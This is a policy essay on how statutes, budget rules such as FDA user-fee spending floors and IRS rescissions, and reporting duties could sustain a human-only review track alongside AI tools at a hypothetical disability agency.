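New York's LOADinG Act (Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-making in Government), which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2024, bars state agencies from using AI in ways that displace current workers, reduce their regular hours or pay, or transfer their existing duties to an AI system. Public-sector unions are the most likely enforcers, because they have members in the affected offices who would notice such changes and because the law preserves their rights under existing contracts.

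These terms would make it harder to lay off the five unaided examiners on the grounds that a tool could do their work. But they protect the examiners' jobs more than the practice of reviewing without the tool. An agency could keep all five employed at the same pay and have them use the tool like everyone else, which would end the independent check. It could also wait for them to retire, leaving no displaced worker to complain.

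A memorandum that the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in March 2024 came closest to a federal requirement for an AI-free track. It applied to AI that affects people's rights, such as a tool that helps decide benefit claims. If a person contested a harmful result, the agency had to offer timely human consideration through a "fallback and escalation system". Agencies also had to let people opt out of the AI in favour of a human alternative. Both duties applied only where practicable, and an agency's chief AI officer could waive them. Even so, an agency that offered a real opt-out would have needed some staff who could still decide cases without the tool.

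The opt-out was in force for about four months. Agencies had to comply by 1 December 2024, and in April 2025 the Trump administration replaced the memorandum with its own. The new version covers "high-impact" AI and gave agencies a year to adopt its safeguards or stop using any tool that did not comply. It still provides for "timely human review" and a chance to appeal, where appropriate, for people affected by AI-enabled decisions, but it dropped the general right to opt out. It also requires a fail-safe to limit serious harm, though an agency could meet that requirement by switching the tool off, without keeping anyone ready to take over.

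The budget office and the agencies' own AI officers enforce these rules. A claimant would struggle to enforce them in court, because a memorandum like this is an instruction within the executive branch, not a law that gives her a right to sue. The next administration can replace it as easily as this one did. Under the 2025 terms, the person who hears her appeal may begin by reading the tool's summary of her file.

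## Funding rules that make review harder to cut

Reviewers whose jobs are protected by law still need salaries, and most federal salaries depend on money that Congress has to renew every year. Congress has tried several ways to make funding steadier for drug reviewers, disability reviews, contracting staff and tax auditors. None of these people work on an AI-free track, but their budgets show how well each method withstands attempts to cut spending.

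### A separate budget line

Suppose the five examiners on the hypothetical disability agency's AI-free track each cost $120,000 a year, or $600,000 in total. Under a lump-sum appropriation, managers can close the track and spend that money on software. If the law reserves $600,000 of the appropriation for deciding claims without AI, they can't lawfully spend it on anything else. They would have to ask Congress to move it, and the track's supporters would hear of the plan in time to object.

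Congress used to put many of these funding amounts only in the non-binding reports that accompany its spending laws. For fiscal year 2026, it wrote the amounts into the law itself in nearly 60 accounts across 12 departments and agencies, according to *Tight 2026 Non-Defense Funding Rejects Trump’s Proposed Deep Cuts* by the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (CBPP), a left-leaning research group. CBPP thinks the effect of the 2026 safeguards is still unclear.

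In July 2025 GAO considered whether laying off most of the staff of the Homeland Security watchdogs, which are funded from a broader account, amounted to an impoundment. GAO's *Department of Homeland Security* (2025) found no violation. Under the decision, as quoted in Migrant Insider's *DHS Mass Layoffs Pass Legal Muster*, an agency may lay people off to save money as long as it spends any net savings on something else the appropriation allows. This followed a decades-old precedent (Government Executive, 2025). If an appropriation allows only unaided review, the agency has nothing else to spend the savings on.

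A separate budget line stops managers from moving money quietly, but it doesn't require them to spend it. It also makes a program easier to find and cancel. The Corporation for Public Broadcasting had its own line until 2025, when President Trump persuaded Congress to take the money back, and it received nothing for 2026.

### Drug-review fees with a spending condition

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charges companies for reviewing their prescription drugs. In fiscal year 2025 these fees paid for 77 percent of the $1.76 billion that the reviews cost. Money from industry on this scale might tempt Congress or the agency to spend less public money on review, so the law makes the fees conditional. FDA may use them only if its spending on drug review from ordinary appropriations stays above a floor:

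floor = spending in 1997 × (recent price index ÷ price index in October 1996)

FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025* gives the figures for that year:

$147,959,689 × (307.671 ÷ 158.3) ≈ $287.6 million

Under the U.S. Code, a shortfall of up to 3 percent doesn't count. If the shortfall is between 3 and 5 percent, FDA can still use the fees but must reduce what it charges companies two years later. Beyond 5 percent, it can't use the fees. The table applies these rules to the 2025 floor. The first row shows what happened, and the other rows are hypothetical.

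| Appropriated spending on drug review | Shortfall | Effect on fees |
|---|---|---|
| $399 million | None | FDA can use them |
| $280 million | 2.6% | FDA can use them |
| $275 million | 4.4% | FDA can use them but must later charge about $3.9 million less |
| $273 million | 5.1% | FDA can't use them |

A budget office that made the cut between the last two rows would save $2 million, but FDA would lose the use of the $1.36 billion in fees it spent that year. Since 2012 the condition has governed only whether FDA may use the fees, so companies might keep paying fees that the agency couldn't spend. Separately, FDA must refund the fees if its total appropriation for salaries and expenses falls below its 1997 level, adjusted for inflation, but in 2025 that appropriation was more than twice the minimum.

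The spending floor was tested in April 2025, when the health department began cutting about 3,500 FDA jobs. The department said it would spare reviewers and inspectors, but the reviewers lost many of their support staff. The greatest concern was the fee program for biosimilars, a smaller program that covers near-copies of complex drugs made from living cells. In Axios' *FDA cuts threaten medical product review programs* (2025), one official said that only "extraordinary measures" or invented numbers could keep the program's spending above the floor. If spending fell below it, FDA might have had to return money it had already spent, and Citeline's *Missing BsUFA Revenue Trigger Could Open US FDA Staff To Criminal Penalty* raised the possibility that FDA staff could face fines or jail.

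Both programs met their conditions. FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Biosimilar User Fee Act FY 2025* shows that the agency spent $33.6 million of appropriated money on biosimilar review, against a floor of $26.6 million. The law allows a 15 percent shortfall in this program, so the effective minimum was $22.6 million. FDA's spending in 2021 and 2022, about $22.3 million and $22.4 million, would have fallen below that minimum.

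This is weak evidence that the condition saved any jobs. FDA's appropriated spending on prescription drugs was 39 percent above the floor, so the agency could have cut more than a quarter of it without losing the fees. The floor is based on 1997 spending and rises with prices but not with workload, and over the decades spending on the program has grown faster than the floor.

The condition also measures spending, which can stay level while review declines. FDA counted 5,153 staff-years of work on prescription drugs in 2025, up from 5,001 the year before, but that count includes approved leave. Staff-years rose by 43 percent at headquarters and fell by 18 percent at the inspections office, though some of this may reflect a reorganisation. The fees also included money for new reviewers, most of whom FDA did not hire. Its main drug center filled one of four such positions for prescription drugs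 and one of seven for biosimilars.

Drug companies noticed that they were paying more while FDA staff were leaving. Gingery (2026), in *US FDA Layoffs Did Not Curtail Some PDUFA Spending*, reports the increase in payroll costs. Eglovitch (2026), in *PDUFA VIII*, writes that industry representatives questioned it in February 2026 during talks about renewing the program, which expires in September 2027. Because the companies pay fees and take part in these talks, they can ask where the money went, which few claimants could do. But they also have a say in the terms on which FDA reviews their products, and speed matters a great deal to them.

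A spending floor can protect review at the expense of other work. FDA employees feared that the House's spending bill for 2026 would force the agency to cut other programs to stay above its floors, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Could Miss User Fee Spending Triggers*. In the renewal talks, FDA has proposed matching the drug program's tolerance for shortfalls to that of other programs. With the 15 percent tolerance that applies to biosimilars, appropriated spending could have fallen to $244 million in 2025 before FDA lost its fees.

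### Reviews outside the spending caps

Congress underfunds some reviews that save more than they cost, partly because the cost and the savings fall in different parts of the budget. Social Security's staff costs come out of annual appropriations, which Congress has often capped, while benefits do not. A committee working under a cap must take each extra dollar for reviewers from something else, even if that dollar later saves nine dollars in benefits.

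The Budget Control Act of 2011 capped spending but made exceptions, called program-integrity adjustments, for some review work. If Congress provided a base of $273 million under the cap for checking whether people still qualified for disability and related benefits, it could add a further sum that didn't count against the cap. A similar rule for controlling health-care fraud had a base of $311 million. When Congress revived the caps for 2024 and 2025, it allowed about $1.6 billion a year above the base for Social Security and just over $600 million a year above the base for health-care fraud.

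Social Security's actuaries have estimated that each dollar spent on disability reviews saves roughly $9 over ten years. The government's health-fraud program reported recovering $2.80 per dollar spent over fiscal years 2021 to 2023. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is a forecast and the second is based on money already returned.

The number of overdue disability reviews has closely tracked funding. An earlier exemption, from 1996 to 2002, provided roughly $4 billion, and Social Security cleared its backlog. After the exemption ended, full medical reviews fell by about two-thirds between 2004 and 2008, and the agency's inspector general reported in 2010 that the backlog was heading for 1.5 million. After the 2011 law, full medical reviews rose from about 443,000 in 2012 to about 897,000 in 2018, when the agency again announced that it had no backlog. This is the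 best evidence that a funding rule can sustain review, because the backlog was cleared under both funding rules and reviews fell sharply in between.

An exemption from a spending cap allows Congress to spend more but doesn't require it to. In 2012 Congress used $483 million of the $623 million that the law allowed for Social Security. An exemption also has no effect without a cap, and the legally enforced caps ended with fiscal year 2025.

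Social Security uses these reviews to check whether someone should stop receiving benefits, and the $9 comes from payments that end. The savings therefore also favor looking for people who should lose benefits. Social Security gets no similar adjustment to look for people it wrongly refused, because finding them costs money.

### A levy on defence contracts

The Defense Department's acquisition workforce awards contracts and checks what suppliers deliver. In the 1990s, after the end of the Cold War reduced military spending, the department's acquisition organisations shrank from roughly 460,000 people to 230,000. Congress ordered some of the cuts. The wars in Afghanistan and Iraq then sharply increased the number of contracts, and investigators uncovered bribery among the Army's contracting staff in Kuwait.

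The Army asked a commission under Jacques Gansler, a former head of Pentagon procurement, to find out what had gone wrong. Its 2007 report, *Urgent Reform Required*, described a workforce that had not grown with its workload. Only 56 percent of the soldiers and 53 percent of the civilians in Army contracting were certified for their positions. The commission recommended adding 400 soldiers and 1,000 civilians to the contracting staff. It blamed the Army's organisation and culture as well as staff numbers, so the 1990s cuts were probably one cause among several.

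Congress created the Defense Acquisition Workforce Development Fund in January 2008 and originally financed it with a levy. Each part of the Defense Department had to pay in a share of what it spent on contracted services, starting at 0.5 percent and scheduled to rise to 2 percent. Funding for the people who oversee purchasing would therefore grow as the department bought more services. The fund couldn't pay the basic salaries of existing staff, so managers couldn't use it to replace money they were already spending on those salaries.

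In 2009 Defense Secretary Robert Gates announced plans to hire 9,000 acquisition staff and convert 11,000 contractor jobs into government ones. The fund paid for several thousand hires in its early years. The department's acquisition workforce, counted more narrowly than in the 1990s, grew from about 126,000 in 2008 to about 153,000 in 2015. The military services paid for some of that growth from their own budgets, not from the fund.

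Congress soon replaced the percentages with dollar targets and let the department meet them with unused appropriations from earlier years. Later it dropped the levy and funded the program through annual appropriations, which fell from $400 million in 2020 to about $88 million in 2021. GAO had repeatedly criticised the department for spending the money slowly and carrying over large balances. The fund had also largely met its goal by then, which made it harder to defend. It paid new hires' salaries for only their first few years, after which the services had to pay them from other money. The added positions therefore outlasted the levy, but a future cut could still eliminate them.

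### Eighty billion dollars for the IRS

The largest recent attempt to give reviewers steady funding was the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which gave the IRS about $80 billion to spend by September 2031. More than half was for enforcement, including audits. The agency could hire people who needed years of training without worrying each year about whether it could still pay them. But Congress can take back money an agency hasn't yet committed, and it has done so four times.

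| Law | Amount taken back |
|---|---|
| Debt-limit law, June 2023 | $1.4 billion |
| Spending law, March 2024 | $20.2 billion |
| Full-year stopgap law, March 2025 | $20.2 billion |
| Spending law, early 2026 | $11.7 billion |
| Total | $53.5 billion |

*House Republican 2027 Funding Bills Fall Far Short of What Is Needed* (Master, Duke and colleagues, 2026) reports that less than $10 billion remained in July 2026. The IRS had lost over a quarter of its staff since January 2025, and the House's proposed 2027 budget would cut its annual enforcement funding by a further 28 percent.

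Many Republicans opposed the money from the beginning, but it also became a convenient source of savings. Government Executive's *Funding rescissions, re-staffing initiatives and other major takeaways* reports that the $11.7 billion rescission was part of a spending package otherwise unrelated to the IRS. CBPP describes it as one of the offsets that accompanied that year's spending levels. A committee that wanted money for something else could take dollars the IRS was saving for 2030, without closing any office that year.

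A good return on the money didn't protect it either. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2024 that taking back $20 billion would reduce tax revenue by $44 billion over a decade, leaving the government $24 billion worse off. Under Congress's scoring rules, however, the $20 billion counted as a saving and the lost revenue was left out.

Money for spare capacity is especially vulnerable to this kind of diversion. If the disability agency set aside $10 million over several years to call up its reserve, the money would go unspent until the AI tool failed.

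### When the executive doesn't spend the money

All these arrangements depend on agencies spending what Congress gives them, which the Impoundment Control Act is supposed to ensure. GAO's *Impoundment Control Act* explains that a President may delay spending within a fiscal year for only a few reasons, including savings from "greater efficiency of operations". An administration could try to use an AI tool to justify a delay on those grounds, though the delay would have to end with the fiscal year. To cancel the money permanently, the President can ask Congress for a rescission and withhold the money for 45 days of continuous session. If Congress doesn't agree in that time, he must release it.

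The Impoundment Control Act lets a president withhold money for 45 days while Congress considers a proposal to rescind it, so money withheld late in the fiscal year can expire without Congress agreeing. On 28 August 2025, 33 days before the fiscal year ended, President Trump proposed rescinding $4.9 billion in foreign aid, much of which would expire before the 45 days were up. GAO says the law does not permit such "pocket rescissions". But in September the Supreme Court let the administration keep withholding $4 billion while a lawsuit continued, and said the act probably barred the aid groups from suing in the way they had. One-year appropriations, which pay most reviewers, are the easiest to cancel like this. Multi-year money would not expire that autumn, but Congress could still agree to rescind it.

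GAO lists ten decisions from 2025 and found at least a partial violation in six of them, including decisions on money for the Head Start preschool program and research grants from the National Institutes of Health. GAO found that the Institute of Museum and Library Services broke the law when it stopped performing its functions and withheld the money for them, but that Homeland Security did not when it laid off its oversight staff. A short delay can also be lawful. In *Department of the Interior*, GAO accepted a 30-day pause in a water-recycling program, partly because the department had resumed payments and planned to spend all the money in time.

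These findings have little force on their own. The White House has said GAO's view of the law does not bind it. GAO can sue to have money released, but it had not decided whether to do so when a spokesperson called a lawsuit a "last resort" in MeriTalk's *GAO Flags ICA Violations, Remains Undecided on Lawsuits*.

### Staff who leave while the money stays

An administration may be able to reduce the number of reviewers without withholding funding. Congress funded federal staffing in 2025 at roughly the same level as in 2024, even as the workforce shrank, according to CBPP's *Administration’s Radical Personnel Cuts Bypassed Congress and Lacked Transparency*. The President's 2026 budget proposed about 4,500 fewer staff at Veterans Affairs, but the department lost nearly 28,000 through buyouts and attrition. The National Science Foundation's staff fell by 28 percent, while Congress was considering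 a funding cut of only 3 percent.

Agencies could spend much of the protected money on deferred resignation offers, which give employees paid leave before they resign. If the disability agency had a protected $600,000 for its five examiners and all five accepted such an offer in January, most of that year's money could go to their leave. The accounts would show that the agency had spent the money as Congress intended, even though nobody had decided a claim by hand since January.

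The next budget can then make the loss permanent. Government Executive reports that the 2026 spending laws mostly reduced staffing money to match the smaller workforce, although Congress made exceptions such as $50 million for hiring at Social Security. If three of the five examiners leave and a hiring freeze keeps their posts empty, the agency will spend $240,000 on salaries the following year, and a budget office could reasonably ask why the agency needs $600,000. The 2026 staffing clauses do little to prevent such a cut because they don't specify how many staff an agency must keep.

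### Paying for an AI-free track

The five examiners bring in no fees, and it would be hard to justify exempting them on the basis of savings. Suppose that, of the 60 wrong decisions they find in a year, 20 are approvals and 40 are refusals, and that a benefit is worth $1,500 a month. Stopping the 20 wrong payments saves $360,000 a year, while paying the 40 people wrongly refused costs $720,000. The track corrects errors as intended, but it adds $360,000 a year to the benefit bill on top of its own cost.

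A levy like the one that originally financed the defence fund would suit the track better. If the agency spent $20 million a year on AI tools, a 3 percent levy would raise $600,000, enough to pay for all five examiners. An agency that spent $2 million would raise only $60,000, enough for half an examiner, so small agencies would have to pool the levy. The percentage should stay in the law, because the defence fund became much easier to shrink once Congress set its size each year.

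Congress could also apply the FDA's condition without charging fees. The disability agency could spend its $20 million on AI only in years when it paid for unaided review. A manager who closed the track to save $600,000 would then lose the tool, and the supplier would have a reason to lobby for the examiners. That threat is credible only if the agency can operate without the tool for a while, and it would struggle to process 42,000 claims a year by hand. A smaller penalty, such as losing a tenth of the AI money, would still cost the agency $2 million and would be easier to enforce.

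Both rules should depend on how many claims the examiners decide from the evidence, because an agency could easily meet a spending requirement by putting examiners on paid leave. A budget line would be a sensible first step while Congress considered anything more elaborate, since it needs only a sentence in a spending law. The reserve is harder to finance because a large unspent balance is tempting to cut. It would be safer to fund the reservists' two weeks of practice each year and ask Congress for emergency money if the agency had to call them up. The practice would take the equivalent of 7.4 full-time staff and cost about $890,000 a year.

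## Reporting duties that make a cut visible

A budget line protects the AI-free track only if somebody notices when the track stops working. Suppose three of the hypothetical disability agency's five unaided examiners resign during a hiring freeze. The track shrinks without anyone having to defend a decision to cut it. If the law required the agency's director to sign a quarterly statement of the track's output, she would have to report that it had completed 200 claims instead of 500. The statement would show the size of the loss and identify an official responsible for it. But that helps only if someone reads the statement and can respond, for instance by calling the director to a hearing or withholding money.

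### What the federal headcount shows

For most of 2025, Congress and the public could not see where federal staff were being cut. OPM concedes that its old data site, FedScope, ran six months or more behind. According to OPM's notes, the site's March 2025 figures counted people on paid leave pending resignation as current employees, so an office could look fully staffed when nobody was working there. The Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit, pointed out in *Latest FedScope data offers a glimpse into federal workforce changes under DOGE* that OPM had also moved a category of dismissals that included many probationary employees into "other separations", which also covers deaths. The Partnership kept its own tally from news and government reports, but CBPP thinks it captured only about two-thirds of the announced departures.

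In January 2026 OPM launched a replacement for FedScope that it updates monthly. OPM's *Data Downloads* page shows that it published the figures for the end of September on 4 November. The smallest unit on the site is the subagency, but some watchdogs have their own entry. OPM's *Data Quality* page lists the Interior Department's Office of Inspector General separately, for example. If that office lost a third of its staff, anyone could find out about five weeks after the end of the month. The site also covers the use of administrative leave, which FedScope did not.

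The new site would show much less about the AI-free track. The five examiners would probably share a subagency and an occupational code with the other 100, so if three of them left, the site would show 102 examiners instead of 105. If a manager gave all five the AI tool, the site would show no change. An outsider also could not work out who is trained to decide claims without AI, because the site does not include training data, according to OPM's *Data Sources*.

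Even the headcounts can mislead. The first release of the June 2026 figures lacked about 83,000 Defense Department records, roughly an eighth of its civilian staff, because the department had changed how it processed data. A reader who compared May with June could have mistaken the gap for a mass layoff. OPM's *Release Notes* (2026) disclosed the problem at once and reported that the last missing records were restored in October. The November release lacked about 10,000 other records, which OPM also disclosed.

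### Missing answers and thin reports

GAO asks agencies for staffing data directly, but an agency can decline to answer. For GAO's June 2026 update on 24 large agencies, the Small Business Administration and the US Agency for International Development supplied no data. GAO used OPM's site to establish that they had lost 37 percent and 95 percent of their staff, respectively, but the agencies could still withhold the details. The five examiners would not appear even in a complete reply, because GAO replaces the count for any group of ten or fewer with an asterisk.

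The first five members of Congress on GAO's list of requesters were ranking members, the senior members of the minority party on their committees or subcommittees. They could publicise the figures, but the majority controlled the hearings. Their party won both chambers in November 2026, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes incoming chairs who already promise investigations into technology companies and government technology. The same staffing figures could therefore have more effect in 2027 than in 2026, even with no change in the duty to report them.

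Some reports never reach Congress or the public. The October 2025 hiring order requires agencies to send staffing plans and quarterly updates to OPM and the White House budget office. CBPP wrote in January 2026 that the plans were not public and might never be.

The Department of Homeland Security submitted its legally required annual civil rights report but cut it from 129 pages to 17. The report covered the fiscal year that ended in September 2024, so even a full version would not have covered the March 2025 layoffs. Former employees told Congress that the report understated the number, scope and outcome of complaints and investigations. They said it left out work on the immigration detainee locator system, disaster relief management and the use of a migrant centre at Guantanamo Bay. The department replied that its new managers had inherited inflated statistics and had given Congress an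 accurate account, according to Michigan Public's *DHS shutdown hurts families' access to detention facilities, Democrat says* (2026).

The page count doesn't settle who is right, because a shorter report can be a better one. Someone outside the department would have to compare the report with the case files. The annual reporting requirement did at least let the former employees compare one year's report with another's and complain about the obvious drop. A law requiring the same figures each year would have made it harder to leave things out.

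Advance notice is meant to give Congress time to object before an office closes. The Homeland Security Act generally lets the secretary discontinue a unit only 60 days after notifying the relevant committees and explaining why. The department called its removal of the watchdogs' staff a layoff instead of a discontinuation. It told those staff to stop work on 21 March 2025. If it had also notified the committees that day, the 60 days would have ended three days before the dismissals were due, so the department could have waited the full period while no one handled complaints. The waiting period therefore protects the work only if it begins before staff are told to stop.

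Notice requirements also work better for closures than for gradual staff losses, because an office that shrinks by resignation has no closing date. The disability agency decides about 167 claims a month on its AI-free track. A law could require the agency to notify Congress within ten days after any month in which it decides fewer than 150 of these claims, whatever the reason.

### Counting jobs lost to AI

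Several bills in Congress would make employers report what AI does to jobs. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025) in November 2025, and the Senate referred it to its labor committee. It covers federal agencies as well as listed companies. They would have to report to the Labor Department within 30 days of each quarter's end, according to Workplace Privacy Report (2025), a law-firm blog. The bill's text gives the department another 30 days to publish the figures. Two Democrats and a Republican introduced a House version in June 2026. Neither bill had become law by early December, and both will lapse if they don't pass before the new Congress meets in January.

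These bills depend on employers to say that AI was the cause. *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, a review by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI. New York has asked employers since 2025 whether AI contributed to a mass layoff, and no notice cited it in the first year. Yet Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counted 142,393 job cuts nationwide that employers attributed to AI between January and November 2026. The two figures cover different places and kinds of announcement, but they suggest that employers may cite AI more readily to investors than on a state form. An employment lawyer told Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, that "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" without clear guidance.

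An agency might truthfully report no AI-related layoffs even though its unaided reviewers have resigned. The disability agency could also close its track to save money and move all five examiners to other jobs within the agency.

Warner and the Republican senator Ted Budd have proposed a looser alternative, the Workforce Transparency Act. According to FedScoop's *Senators seek Labor-led database on AI workforce impacts*, taking part would be voluntary, and agencies could not penalise anyone who declined. An organisation that wanted to hide its workforce changes would have little reason to take part.

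### What the track would have to report

None of these duties shows whether a person has checked a decision without using AI. To show this, the disability agency would have to publish five figures of its own, and a manager could improve each figure without improving the track.

| Figure | How a manager could game it | How an outside auditor could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Claims completed without AI | Choose short files, or let examiners read the tool's summaries | Draw the claims at random and inspect the computer logs |
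| Disagreements with AI-assisted decisions | Tell examiners the first result, or count only large differences | Plant mistakes in drafts for old claims and see whether examiners repeat them |
| Errors found on later examination | Settle doubtful disagreements in the tool's favour | Decide some of the disputed claims again |
| Days to reach a stated output with the tools off | Pick a quiet week and the best staff | Choose the week and the people |
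| Staff qualified to work unaided | Count everyone who ever took the course | Test a random few on claims with known answers |

Disagreement is the easiest of the five to misread. In the earlier example, AI-assisted decisions were wrong 3 percent of the time and unaided ones 5 percent, so the two differed on about 154 of the 2,000 sampled claims, or 7.7 percent. Even if the tool were perfect, the unaided examiners would still disagree with it on the 5 percent of claims they got wrong. A fall in disagreement to 1 percent would therefore mean that the examiners had either improved a great deal or been looking at the drafts, though a manager might announce it as a sign that the tool had become nearly perfect.

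The number of errors depends on what the agency counts as an error, which is why Veterans Affairs looks more accurate when measured by individual medical issue than by whole claim. The disability agency should have to publish both rates, with definitions it can't change from year to year.

### Why a drill is harder to fake

An agency can raise its count of qualified staff by editing a list, but it can do well in a timed drill only by producing decisions that someone else can check. If it can do that without the tool, it has the capacity the drill is meant to test.

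Suppose an auditor picks 20 ordinary examiners and 20 reservists, switches off their access to the tool and gives them 400 claims, which is about one working day's intake for the whole agency. At 3.9 hours a claim, each person should decide about two a day.

| What happens in the drill | People on the list | Claims decided a day | Days to decide 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone comes and works at the normal pace | 40 | 80 | 5 |
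| Only 12 reservists come, and work at three-quarters of the pace | 40 | 58 | 6.9 |
| The 20 ordinary examiners have also slowed to half the pace | 40 | 38 | 10.5 |

The headcount is 40 in every row, but the agency takes twice as long in the last row as in the first. Examiners could still finish quickly by deciding carelessly, so the auditor should mix in claims with known answers and fail the agency if accuracy drops. Managers who expect a drill may hold extra practice beforehand. That inflates the result, but it also leaves people better prepared, whereas adding names to a list does not.

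The five-day drill would put the agency only about 100 claims behind, because the 20 ordinary examiners would still close about 500 claims using the tool. The reservists could do the drill during the two weeks they already spend practising.

### One design for the disability agency

Congress could combine these reports with the legal and financial protections available to the agency. A statute would require the agency to decide 2,000 randomly drawn claims a year without AI, bar the examiners from seeing the tool's output, and make the director sign and publish the five figures every quarter. The examiners would have their own budget line of $600,000. Congress would also hold back $2 million of the agency's $20 million AI budget and release $1,000 for each claim an auditor certified. The same auditor would run the yearly drill.

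Paying by the claim works better than an all-or-nothing target. If missing the target of 2,000 claims meant losing the whole $2 million, a manager who knew in July that he would miss it would have no reason to keep going. With payment by the claim, if three of the five examiners left for a full year, the agency would save $360,000 in pay but lose $1.2 million in AI funding. To replace them, it could move three ordinary examiners to the track or ask for an exemption from the hiring freeze because the law requires the work.

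The auditor should be GAO or another body that answers to Congress, since a president can dismiss an inspector general. Deciding 100 of the 2,000 claims again to check their quality would take a quarter of one examiner's year. The agency would get no money for claims the auditor couldn't inspect, so refusing to answer would reduce its funding. The money would depend on the certificate even if nobody in Congress read the report.

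The table applies this design to what went wrong at real agencies in 2025 and 2026.

| What happened | What would have helped | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security kept its watchdog offices open with a handful of staff | A fixed number of cases, with money lost for each one missed | Officials may prefer to lose the money |
| Resignations and hiring freezes emptied posts across the government | The same rule, because it applies however people leave | Replacements need time to train |
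| The Education Department paid civil rights staff not to work | Releasing money for completed cases instead of salaries | The budget line could still pay for leave |
| Homeland Security shortened its civil rights report | Fixed figures and an auditor with access to the files | Managers may ignore the findings |
| Two agencies gave GAO no data | No money without a certificate | An agency that is closing has no use for AI money |
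| FEMA's call center contracts expired during a flood | A drill that includes getting the contracts signed | The contracts may lapse after the drill |
| The detention ombudsman's office closed when a spending law omitted its money | Nothing in the design | The duty stays in law with nobody paid to do it |
| Congress took back money it had given the IRS | Nothing in the design | Congress can do the same to the track |

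The $2 million is a strong incentive only for officials who want the tool. Homeland Security's leaders described their watchdogs as adversaries, and officials with that attitude might gladly give up a tenth of a software budget to be rid of them. Claimants may also wait longer for decisions if an agency has less money for AI.

Managers could also meet every requirement and leave the tool's faults in place, much as Australia's welfare department kept averaging incomes after a tribunal had rejected the practice. Congress could require the director to respond in writing to each recurring fault within 60 days and say whether the agency would reopen the affected claims. She could still refuse to reopen them, but a claimant's lawyer could then show a court her refusal and the evidence of the fault.
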